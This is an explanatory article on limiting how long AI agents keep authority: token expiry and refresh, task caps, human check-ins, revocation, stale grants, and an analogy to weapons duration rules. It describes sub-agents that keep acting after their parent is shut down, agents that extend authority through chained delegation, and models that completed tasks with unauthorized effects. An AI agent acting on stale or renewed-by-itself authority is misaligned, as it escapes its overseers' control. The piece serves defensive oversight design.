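# Time-limited authority for AI agents through expiring credentials, task caps and human reauthorization

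## What does it mean for an AI agent's authority to run out?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as querying a database, editing files, sending email or placing an order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in and sharing access online, distinguishes agents from ordinary software because they act on decisions the model makes during the run rather than on rules a programmer wrote in advance.

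An agent doesn't need a person to approve each of those decisions, so it can keep acting for hours after anyone last checked on it. One response is to put a time limit on its authority. Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons would limit how long a weapon may operate without human input, and software has similar time limits. But "the agent's authority ran out at midnight" can describe several different events, and a system may make one of them happen on schedule while postponing the others indefinitely.

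### How authority reaches the agent

Suppose an engineer starts an agent at 18:00 to move her company's customer database to a new server overnight. She watches the first few minutes, sees nothing wrong and goes home until 08:00.

The engineer is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and from whom its authority comes. Her own authority comes from the company, which owns the data and decides who may access it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a chain that runs from the human user through the organisation that configures the agent, the agent itself and any sub-agents it starts, to the databases and services they use. It uses "principal" more broadly, for every link in the chain. In a well-built system, authority can only narrow as it passes down this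 chain.

The database server receives only a request with a credential attached. A credential is data that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things. When the engineer approves the job, the company's login system issues the agent two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. The agent presents the access token with each request. Access tokens are usually valid for minutes or hours, and this one lasts one hour. The refresh token lasts longer, thirty days in this example, and the agent can exchange it for new access tokens without asking the engineer again. A credential's lifetime is the time between its issue and its end. Some designs also tie access tokens to a mandate. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person approves a mandate with an end date, the service registers the agent's own credential against that mandate, and the agent gets a short-lived access token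 only if the mandate is still in force and permits the action.

A credential usually records less than the principal intended. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use "grant" for the part of a user's authority that she delegates for a task under stated conditions, and they give an example of how those conditions can get lost. A user allows her agent to email one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that says only "may send mail". A mail service that checks this credential correctly would also deliver the summary to Bob. In the database example, the engineer's grant is "move the customer records to the new server tonight", and the token amounts to "read and write on both servers until 19:00". The token leaves out both the purpose and the end of the job, because nothing in it refers to the job. Surapani and colleagues criticize OAuth, the standard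 that most services use for delegated access, on the same grounds, because its ordinary permission labels do not encode what a task is for or that access should end when the task does.

### Expiry and revocation, renewal and reauthorization

A credential expires when its validity ends at a time fixed in advance, without anyone having to act. The first access token stops working at 19:00 whether or not the engineer remembers it. Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, and it requires someone to act and services to be notified. If a colleague notices at 18:20 that the new server has a faulty disk, he has to find the right token and withdraw it, and notice of the withdrawal has to reach every service that accepts the token. South describes revocation as a largely unsolved problem where agents pass narrowed copies of a token to other agents without contacting the issuer,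 because no clear and immediate mechanism carries the withdrawal to the copies. Expiry needs no message, but the time chosen beforehand may be too late, and in this example it would leave the token valid for forty minutes after the colleague noticed the fault.

The second pair of terms, renewal and reauthorization, matters more for an agent that works through the night. Renewal is any extension of authority past its expiry, whether a machine or a person grants it. Reauthorization is a renewal that requires a new decision by a person.

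At 19:00, the agent's software sends in the refresh token and gets a new access token, and it does so again every hour through the night. By 08:00 the agent has used fourteen access tokens and renewed its access thirteen times, but a person has made only one decision, at 18:00. The company could truthfully report that none of its agents' access tokens lasts longer than an hour. Nothing has malfunctioned, since long tasks outlive their first access tokens and South recommends secure refresh for this situation. Bucci, Caballero and Karp object that refreshing a token at three in the morning "does not re-authorize the mission provisioned at 9 AM". Their paper, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, is a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a group that works on standards for digital identity.

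Shorter intervals do not change this. A heartbeat is a signed message sent at short intervals, without which dependent credentials stop working. If the machine that controls the agent crashes at 23:00, the messages stop and the agent's access ends soon afterwards. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) credits heartbeat-renewed credentials with limiting how long authority survives the loss of a controller. That is useful, but a computer sends the heartbeat and will keep sending it while the engineer sleeps. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) uses the word in a weaker sense, for a message that only shows the agent is still running and has no effect on its credentials. If a server receives nothing for two and a half times the agent's declared interval, it marks the agent unreachable and notifies whoever is watching.

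### Three limits on three different things

Designers have three main ways to limit how long an agent can act: expiring credentials, task caps and check-ins. A task cap is a maximum running time or number of steps, after which the system stops the task. At a check-in, the agent must report to a person and may have to wait for an answer.

| Mechanism | What it limits | In the example | What it leaves alone |
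|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring credential | Access to a service | The token stops working after one hour | How long the agent runs, and whether anyone has thought about the job again |
| Task cap | Running time or number of steps | The scheduler kills the job after eight hours | The credentials, and jobs that other services have already accepted |
| Check-in | Time since the last human decision | The agent must ask the engineer at midnight before it goes on | What the agent can reach, and how much it does, between questions |

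In the overnight example so far, the agent has an expiring credential, but it has no task cap and doesn't need human reauthorization. Its token expires every hour, but the agent can keep running for as long as the refresh token lasts, without reporting to anyone.

The reverse is just as easy to build. Suppose the company gives the agent a static API key, a secret string with no end date that works for whoever holds it, and sets a scheduler to kill the process at 02:00. The process stops on time, but the key still works on both servers at 02:01 and will next month too, for the agent's next run or for anyone who found the key in a log file. Some of the night's work may also continue after the cap. At 01:55 the agent could have asked the cloud provider to copy the last forty tables, and the provider will finish the copy without further input from the agent. This is work in flight, meaning actions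 already queued, delegated or accepted by another service when the agent's authority ends. Zhu and Wang give a case in which the operator receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a remote worker still carries out the action because a queue had accepted it earlier.

An agent that has to check in with a human, but has no expiring credential or task cap, keeps its access while it waits for an answer. For example, if it asks a question at midnight while the engineer is asleep, the job stops until morning, but the agent still holds a working key to the customer database. If the agent doesn't have to wait, the check-in is closer to a notification. South describes an intermediate arrangement, an existing standard that sends the approval request to the user's phone and lets the agent work on other parts of the task in the meantime. Adding more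 check-ins doesn't reliably add more oversight, because people review requests less carefully as they accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

An expiry time is also only a rough limit on what an agent can do. South describes an agent that receives a one-line instruction to reallocate an advertising budget and makes hundreds of separate calls in a few seconds. A token that lasts an hour does not usefully limit such an agent. South therefore suggests credentials that stop working after a set number of operations, which limits the possible damage even if revocation comes late. The database agent could be allowed one bulk copy per table, and a second copy of the same table would fail no matter when the agent tried it.

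### Authority that was valid when granted

All of these limits address the problem that circumstances can change after an approval is given. The engineer approved the move based on how things stood at 18:00. Suppose that at 23:30 a colleague on night duty discovers that backups on the new server are failing, and the company postpones the move, but nobody thinks to stop the agent. Its token is genuine and unexpired, so the server accepts it, and the agent keeps moving customer records to a machine without working backups.

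Programmers have long called this kind of fault "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). A program checks that a file is safe to open, someone swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement. Bucci and colleagues apply the idea to delegation. In what they call "Governance TOCTOU", the authority that a system checked at issue is no longer the authority in place when the agent acts, even though no one has broken in and every component works as designed. They argue that the gap matters more now because people used to close it without noticing. An employee who hears that a project has been cancelled stops working on it, but an agent with no way to ask whether the work should continue carries on under its last valid grant. They use the term "ghost execution" for cases where valid credentials keep authorizing actions after the purpose has ended.

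Their remedy is to check authority at the moment of each action and refuse the action if the system cannot confirm that authority still holds, unless someone has deliberately justified an exception, such as emergency access. Authority should end when its justification ends. Time limits play a modest role, as an engineering control that shortens the period in which a stale grant can do harm. On this view, the hourly token was never meant to determine whether the move should go ahead. It could have limited a mistake to an hour, but the automatic refresh removed that limit.

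The draft classifies principals by whether they can still stand behind what the agent is doing. The sleeping engineer counts as "temporarily unavailable" because her absence is expected and bounded, so her earlier intent still holds and nobody needs to wake her. The postponement makes the grant stale, but her absence does not. The draft supports this with argument rather than measurement, and it is an editor's draft that lists no ratified version. It also calls for a live signal of whether the principal still backs the task, but that signal has no agreed specification.

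Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem as gradual. They use "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on, because the task is complete, the user has changed her instructions, the data has become more sensitive or something has corrupted the agent's context. They argue that token expiry deals with only part of this, since a token can outlast its task. Suppose the night goes well and the last table arrives at 02:40. The job is finished, but the access token is valid for another twenty minutes and the refresh token for almost thirty days. A call that was valid as a task's first step may also be invalid as its fiftieth, after several delegations. Surapani and colleagues want the service to check much more than the token's expiry date, including when a person gave the approval, how far the work has got and how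 many actions the agent has already taken.

An obvious fix is to end access when the work that needs it ends. *Lingering Authority* (2026) does this for a coding agent, which gets access to one extra source file when a subgoal calls for it and loses that access when the subgoal closes. Such designs seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found almost no work on retiring tokens once their authority has lapsed, and reports that researchers mostly treat credentials as configuration. After access is granted, the agent can change as well as the facts. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) asks when an old grant should survive a change in the agent's model, memory or tools, which a timestamp cannot determine.

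*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products in real use. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did. These advisories cannot show how often stale authority causes trouble, but a shorter time limit would not have helped in the twelve cases where the approval never applied. The paper also tested five models on tasks in which authority changed along the way, with the authorization rule written into their instructions. Timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorized effects for three of the models and fewer for the other two. Without a signal, all five mostly completed the task with unauthorized effects, even when they could have discovered the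 change by looking. These results suggest that the database agent should not be expected to find out for itself that the company has postponed the move.

Expiry can also come too early. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may expire in the middle of a job and force a reauthorization that does nothing to reconstruct what the access was for. If the company replaced the silent refresh with a prompt on the engineer's phone, she might wake at 03:00, with half the tables on the new server, to a request to extend database access by an hour. The request would not mention the failing backups. She could approve it without learning anything about the state of the job, or refuse and leave the customer records split between two machines.

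## What do weapons rules say about duration, and does the reasoning hold for software?

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is in much the same position as the engineer who starts her agent at 18:00 and goes home. He decides based on what he knows and expects at that moment, and the weapon then acts without further input from him. Diplomats and military lawyers have debated such decisions for more than a decade, and several of their proposals would limit how long a weapon may operate once activated.

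### Duration limits in weapons policy

Much of this work comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons under this definition.

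Nearly ten years earlier, in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), the ICRC examined how weapons already in service were kept under control. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles had one task and a narrow set of targets. Their users also limited where and for how long they operated autonomously, and had a procedure for switching them off. Some offensive weapons had more freedom in time and space, which the ICRC treated as a greater degree of autonomy. Loitering munitions search a wide area for long periods before attacking, and encapsulated torpedoes can lie still underwater for long periods and then attack on their own. The ICRC also noted that underwater weapons are especially difficult to deactivate because people have trouble communicating with them.

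The ICRC listed operating time as one of eight factors for assessing whether an autonomous weapon could be used lawfully. A stationary missile defence that does one job for a short time in uncluttered surroundings might be predictable enough for lawful use. The answer could be very different for a mobile weapon that does several jobs, against different kinds of target, in cluttered surroundings and for a long time. So how strict a one-hour limit is can depend on the weapon and where it is used.

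*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treated time limits as one of several controls. Users can restrict the weapon's targets, tasks, operating time and area. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out while the weapon is active. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. The study recommended combining these controls because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

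The ICRC turned this analysis into recommendations for new law in May 2021 and restated them that August in *Autonomous weapons* (2021). It wanted binding rules to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others, it wanted the rules to limit the duration, area and scale of use, partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". It did not propose a maximum number of hours and left the details to states. It said militaries already used such weapons mostly for limited periods but were interested in using them for longer.

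The US Department of Defense has a related rule in Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive sets no fixed maximum duration either, but it specifies what must happen when the time runs out, which rules out the kind of silent renewal that kept the database agent running all night.

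### The UN expert group's text

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. Paragraph III.7 of the 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. Three of them concern how long a weapon's authority lasts.

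Clause B requires that the people responsible for a weapon be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. One way to do this is to restrict the scale of the operation, which includes the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own. Because the clause lists engagements separately from duration, a short operating time would not by itself justify an unlimited number of strikes.

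Under clause C, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. The text doesn't define mission parameters. If they include operating time, the clause would stop a weapon from extending its own mission. The duration limit in clause B needs some protection of this kind, because a weapon limited to one hour might otherwise reset its own clock every hour and run for a month.

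Under clause D, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The first option corresponds to revocation and the second to expiry, and "and/or" would let a state choose only one. A command link suits a weapon that someone is supervising, but it is no use if the enemy jams the signal or the weapon is on the seabed.

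All of this was provisional, because the group treated no part of the text as agreed until all of it was. By July 2026, the draft had lost a safeguard that restricted these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC objected to this change in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and urged states to keep the four specific measures on human control in what had become paragraph 36.

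The group adopted its non-binding report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran into the early hours of the 5th. States kept changing the text until the end. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States sought flexibility on matters including the exercise of human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

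A clause on mission parameters probably stayed in the adopted text. In an automatic United Nations transcript from a few hours before adoption, Turkey put on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorized. The evidence on duration and self-deactivation is weaker. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that the adopted text still specified how people exercise control, with relevant measures, but he did not list them. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include duration, which is weak evidence that the limit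 stayed in.

Anews reported that the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not open treaty negotiations. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

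### Mines that disable themselves

The CCW has a binding time limit for one simple kind of autonomous weapon, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Under its 1996 Amended Protocol II, no more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

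The backup is called self-deactivation, which the protocol defines as the irreversible exhaustion of a part that the mine needs in order to work, such as a battery. Nobody has to send a command, remember where the mines are or control the ground they lie on. The two mechanisms also fail in different ways, so the battery still runs down if a faulty timer never triggers the self-destruct charge.

Unusually, the protocol also allows for some mines outlasting their time limit and sets how many may do so. An equivalent standard for software would set the maximum share of agents that may still have working access a day after their authority was due to end.

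The protocol sets a different limit for remotely delivered mines that are not anti-personnel, such as anti-vehicle mines. Where feasible, they must stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. This is closer to what people want from a limit, but a mine cannot detect whether its purpose has ended, so the designer has to estimate how long the purpose will last and build in a timer or a battery to match.

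The main problem with anti-personnel mines is that they can't tell a soldier from a child while they are active, and even a perfect timer wouldn't fix that. The ICRC's position paper recounts how states responded to the mines' indiscriminate effects first with restrictions and precautions, then with a full prohibition. The countries that joined the ban gave up self-destructing mines too. They did not consider a time limit an adequate answer to what a mine might do while it was active.

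### When an approval stops covering what happens

The argument for limiting a weapon's operating time has four premises:

1. A person has to judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon she has to do it before activation.
2. Her judgement covers the circumstances that she knew about or could reasonably foresee.
3. Circumstances change after activation, and the weapon can't recognise every change that matters.
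4. The longer the weapon operates, the more likely it is that such a change has occurred.

If all four hold, a weapon that operates for long enough may carry out a strike that no one has judged. So someone must end the operation or make a new judgement before that happens.

The claim that the judgement must come before activation depends partly on when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. Lawyers disagree about whether it begins when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues for activation, because humans must make the legal assessment and have no part in what happens afterwards. It points out that Amended Protocol II similarly applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. On this view, the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing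 for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC's August 2026 working paper gives an example of a change that could invalidate such an assessment. An army uses a civilian bus to transport soldiers, which makes the bus a lawful target for a time, but it goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same to a sensor throughout. People are even harder to assess, because combatants become protected the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

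The ICRC argues that an approval for a period nobody could foresee is defective from the start, even if nothing goes wrong, because the commander never made the assessment that the law requires. To renew a weapon's authority, he would therefore have to assess the next period as well as confirm that nothing important had changed so far. Confirmation alone would be enough if the original approval had been valid and lapsed only when circumstances changed.

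One objection is that a well-drafted approval needn't go stale. If a commander authorizes attacks on warships only, the approval stays sound for as long as warships remain military objects, which they are by nature. The ICRC accepts much of this and wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. A stable class of target can therefore partly replace a short time limit. Dropping the restriction to such targets made the July draft more dependent on its remaining limits. But stability is a matter of degree, since a warship's crew can surrender after the approval is given.

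Some governments also dispute how much renewed judgement the law requires. Turkey said before the September adoption that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting a week later that human control was important, but that states should choose its forms and methods, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. The dispute is over how much change in circumstances a commander's original decision can cover and who decides that.

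### A weapon over the sea and a weapon over a city

The premise that longer operation makes a relevant change more likely is only loosely true, because circumstances change much faster in some places than in others. For example, they would usually change faster for a loitering weapon searching for military vehicles and vessels over a city than for an identical weapon over an empty stretch of sea.

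Suppose changes serious enough to undo the approval happen at random, at a steady average rate. If the average gap between them is T, the chance that at least one has happened after time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). To keep that chance below 5%, the weapon may operate for about 0.05 × T. The limit is about five days over the sea if such a change happens there once every hundred days on average, and about six minutes over the city if it happens there once every two hours. These rates are invented, but they show why a single limit can't suit both cases. A 24-hour limit would leave a 1% chance of such a change at sea and near certainty of one in the city.

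Even the six-minute limit may be too long in the city, because a bus can empty and refill in less time than that and a crowd can enter a street in seconds. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians are not present, so in effect it would keep the weapon out of the city rather than rely on a shorter time limit.

Even at sea, a ceasefire removes the reason for an attack without changing anything in the weapon's surroundings. The water is still empty and the next warship still matches the profile. News of the ceasefire might never reach a torpedo lying underwater. The formula also treats changes as random, but a ceasefire may follow weeks of public negotiation, so the commander could have anticipated it and chosen an earlier end date.

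Time is thus a proxy for change, and often a poor one, but a weapon can measure it without a sensor that recognises surrender or a radio link that reports a ceasefire. A time limit is therefore most useful as a backstop for changes that neither the weapon nor its supervisors would notice in time, and is a poor substitute for observing the target.

### What carries over to software

All of these texts concern weapons, and the ICRC's position paper excludes computer tools that only help commanders make decisions, so applying the argument to AI agents is an analogy. Most of it transfers easily, because the database example also involves approvals, expectations and unnoticed changes. The main exception is the legal duty. The laws of war require a human to assess each attack, and a commander can't waive that requirement for convenience, whereas a company moving its own records can generally accept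 the risk of a somewhat stale approval. For most software, the argument therefore supports a time limit as a sensible precaution that other considerations can more easily outweigh.

The case for time limits is in one respect stronger for agents than for weapons. The ICRC's 2016 analysis raised the fewest concerns about stationary weapons that did one job against one kind of target, and the most about mobile, adaptable weapons with several jobs. A general-purpose agent with access to email, files and a payment system resembles the second kind. The engineer can't list everything such an agent might do overnight, so she can't foresee much of what her approval will cover. A shorter approval period helps, but by the ICRC's reasoning, narrowing the agent's task and tools would also help and might allow a longer period.

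A time limit does less to limit harm when the agent is fast. A weapon carries a certain number of munitions and needs time to find targets, whereas a software agent can do a great deal before one token expires. South suggests an operation-limited credential, which is the software counterpart of the engagement limit in clause B. Speed does leave less time for outside circumstances to change, so a ten-minute job may finish before anyone has postponed the project. But a fast agent also changes the circumstances itself. The engineer approved the move while all the records were on the old server. After the agent has copied, merged and deleted several thousand of them, it makes the next deletion in a situation she has not seen, and elapsed time is a poor measure of how much that situation differs from the one she approved.

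Agents can often pause with little harm, which strengthens the case for a time limit. A loitering munition burns fuel while its operator decides, and a missile defence that switches itself off during an attack leaves people exposed, but an agent can usually save its progress and wait until morning. The choice in the US directive between ending an engagement and obtaining further input is therefore often easier for software, because a person can decide without urgency whether the agent should continue. Some tasks are exceptions, such as a database migration that stops with half the tables on each server. Easy pausing also makes an alternative to the time limit more practical. A service can hold each important action while it checks whether the approval still stands, and the time limit then becomes a backstop, as it is at sea.

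Most agents also stay connected to a network, so people can try to revoke an agent's access when they learn of a change, and don't have to rely on a built-in timer as much as they do with a mine. This weakens the case for expiry where revocation is fast and complete, but not where it might miss some copies of a credential.

It can be hard to say where an agent's boundaries lie, because it may hand work to other agents and services that carry on after it stops. Weapons lawyers have begun to face a similar problem. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the definition that the experts adopted in September, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together". In a networked force, the sensor that finds a target, the one that confirms it and the weapon that strikes it may change with the circumstances, so the combination that makes up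 the system is not necessarily known in advance. A time limit on one component doesn't automatically bind the others. Limiting only the software agent therefore achieves less, which is a reason to put a time limit on each piece of work it delegates.

The case for strict limits is weaker for software mainly because its mistakes are often reversible. Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong bus, but a company can often restore a deleted file or reverse a mistaken configuration. When mistakes are easy to repair, it may be reasonable to let the agent run longer and review the results afterwards. This doesn't extend to emails that have reached outsiders, leaked data or payments to someone who won't return them. Mistakes can also become irreversible during the task. In the database example, the failing backups that put the engineer's approval out of date also leave her unable to repair any damage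 the agent does from then on. If she had allowed a long run because she could always restore the data, that reason would no longer hold either.

The mine can't recharge its battery, but under ordinary software expiry the database agent can replace its hourly token. To end the agent's access the way the battery ends the mine's, the company would need to set a final date that also applies to the refresh token and that the agent can't change. For a job that should take one night, that date would be the next morning rather than thirty days later.

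## How does an expiring credential limit an agent?

The database agent's access token expired thirteen times during the night, and each time the agent kept working. Tracing one request from the engineer's approval onwards shows what those expiries did limit.

### One request from approval to refusal

OAuth was first used in ordinary apps and is now spreading to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, mainly uses OAuth to authorize agents. Before OAuth tokens, according to IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, a website operator that wanted a user's data from another site would ask for her password, store it, log in as her and take whatever the operator thought necessary. A token lets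 her grant narrower access for a limited time.

With a typical setup, the overnight job goes like this:

1. At 18:00 the engineer logs in to the company's authorization server and approves the agent's access to both database servers.
2. The authorization server writes a short record of who approved the access, what the agent may do and when the permission ends, which is 19:00. It signs the record with a private key. The signed record is the access token, and the server sends it to the agent along with a refresh token.
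3. At 18:10 the agent asks a database server for a table and attaches the access token. The database server checks the signature, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the expiry time. It then compares the expiry time with its own clock, confirms that the token permits reading, and returns the table.
4. Just after 19:00 the agent sends another request with the same token. The signature is still good, but the clock has passed the expiry time, so the database server refuses.
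5. The agent's software sends the refresh token to the authorization server, which confirms that the refresh token is genuine and still in force and issues an access token that lasts until 20:00. The agent repeats its request and gets the table.

In step 3 the database server did not contact the authorization server. That makes the check fast, and it still works if the authorization server is down. It also makes revocation difficult, because the database server won't detect that someone withdrew the token at 18:20. Some services instead check every token with the authorization server. Revocation then takes effect quickly, but every request needs an extra network call and depends on the authorization server being reachable.

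Step 5 needs no human decision because the authorization server checks only the refresh token. The approval at 18:00 is therefore enough for as long as that token lasts. Without a refresh token, the engineer would have to log in again every hour.

A refresh token's end date can also move. With rotation, the authorization server replaces the refresh token each time the agent uses it. If every replacement lasts another thirty days, an agent that refreshes hourly will never reach the end date. *Token Lifetime Best Practices*, a practitioner's guide for 2026, gives default lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for access tokens and days to weeks for refresh tokens, but describes the lifetime of a rotated refresh token as "effectively unbounded for active users". A final date prevents this only if the server copies it unchanged into every replacement.

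### How long a stolen token works

If a thief copies an access token with lifetime L at time s after issue, and nobody can revoke it, he can use it for the remaining L − s. This is at most L, when he steals the token at the moment of issue. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, he can use it for L/2 on average. A service whose clock runs slow by ε will accept the token for ε longer, which raises the maximum to L + ε.

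The table compares three lifetimes. The last column assumes that the holder makes 60 calls a minute for the whole of the token's life.

| Lifetime | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Tokens needed to cover 30 days | Calls possible in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1 | 2,592,000 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 90 | 28,800 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 2,880 | 900 |

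A clock one minute slow extends the lifetime of the 15-minute token by about 7% but makes no practical difference to the 30-day one. Shorter lifetimes also make the agent depend more on the authorization server. A half-hour outage will stop every agent that uses 15-minute tokens.

The average of L/2 applies to a thief who copies a whole store of tokens at once, because some are new and others old. It understates the time he has if he can choose the newest. If he has continuing access to the agent's machine, he can copy each new token as it arrives, so the token lifetime doesn't limit him until he loses that access. The average also applies without a theft. If the engineer loses confidence in the agent at a random moment and cannot revoke its token, the agent has L/2 left on average.

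Where revocation works, a stolen token is exposed for its remaining life or for the time D needed to notice the theft and withdraw the token everywhere, whichever is shorter. When D is shorter than the token's full lifetime L, the average exposure is D − D²/(2L). If a company needs one hour to notice and revoke, a 30-day token is exposed for almost 60 minutes on average and an 8-hour token for about 56, so a lifetime ninety times shorter reduces the exposure by less than four minutes. Only a lifetime shorter than the hour makes much difference. A 15-minute token brings the average down to 7.5 minutes. IDPro also puts revocation first, advising that an organisation should ideally revoke tokens in real time according to risk, and that one that can't do so needs to choose its lifetimes carefully.

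### Counting calls instead of minutes

A credential that expires after 15 minutes still allows 900 calls at 60 calls a minute, and real agents can be faster. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) ran five agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and killed the program that controlled them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made another 175 tool calls in the next 44.7 seconds, and the tokens still had nearly an hour left. At that rate, the five agents could make about 3,500 calls in 15 minutes.

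A use-count limit caps the number of calls directly. If a token permits N calls and lasts L minutes, an agent making r calls a minute gets N or r × L calls, whichever is smaller. A 15-minute token with a limit of 50 calls would stop an agent making 60 calls a minute after 50 seconds, while a slow enough agent would reach the time limit first. Designers need both limits, because a token with unused calls and no expiry date would still work a year later.

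A cap on calls is harder to enforce than an expiry time. Any service with a clock can check an expiry time, but a signed token can't record its own use, since the agent could always present an earlier copy, so the service has to keep the count. If three services accept the token and each counts to 50 separately, the agent can make 150 calls. A shared counter fixes this, but every service must then check it before acting, which gives up the independence of step 3. Retries can also use up the cap. When a connection drops, the agent may not know whether its last request went through, and trying again can use up a second call on the same work.

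A count of calls is also a poor measure of harm unless the calls are similar, because one call can read a single row and another can delete a whole table. Separate allowances for each kind of call, such as a thousand reads and no deletions, would fit the database job better than a single total.

### Leases and delegated credentials

Long before AI agents, computer scientists had to deal with permission holders that stopped responding. In 1989, Gray and Cheriton proposed leases for networks in which many computers keep copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server must get its agreement before letting anyone else write to the file. A crashed computer could keep the server waiting forever, so each lease ends at a time both sides know in advance. The server can then allow the write without having to find out what went wrong.

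Later systems use the same idea to decide which machine is in charge of a task. Deochake describes two, Chubby and ZooKeeper, in which the holder keeps its lease by sending regular messages and loses it when the messages stop.

A lease expires even when nobody can reach its holder, which is why expiry suits unreliable networks. But a lease protects only against a holder that has stopped communicating, because a computer that is running normally and doing the wrong thing will keep renewing its lease.

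Delegation can extend authority past a token's expiry. Suppose the database agent's token expires at 19:00, and at 18:50 the agent starts a sub-agent with a new hour-long token. The sub-agent can then work until 19:50. If it does the same just before its token expires, the next sub-agent can work until almost 20:50. If each token lasts at most L, authority can last for nearly (k + 1) × L after k such delegations.

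The remedy is to require that a delegated credential expire no later than its parent. When the agent requests a token for its helper, the authorization server sets it to expire at the requested time or when the parent expires, whichever comes first. Every credential in the chain then expires by 19:00. This limit depends on which credential the server treats as the parent. If it uses the refresh token, the helper could get a token that lasts thirty days.

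Even a strict version lets a helper's token remain valid after its parent agent stops early. If the engineer kills the database agent at 18:20, the helper's token still works until 19:00.

### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

Deochake's design, published in May 2026, is meant to close this gap. It addresses what the paper calls the "zombie agent" problem, in which sub-agents keep using valid credentials after the agent that started them is gone. In the paper's example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software and then begins to produce insecure code. The operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents have hour-long tokens and keep publishing the faulty code.

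Under the protocol, a sub-agent needs both its own key and a recent heartbeat from its parent. The parent derives the sub-agent's key from its own and issues a credential tied to the parent's heartbeat key. In each numbered time interval, the parent signs the current number as its heartbeat. The sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to every request, along with its signature over a random challenge from the service, which stops anyone from replaying a recorded request.

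The service confirms that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to this parent, and that the sub-agent signed the challenge. It needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. When the parent stops, its sub-agents run out of fresh heartbeats and every service refuses them, even if nobody receives a shutdown message.

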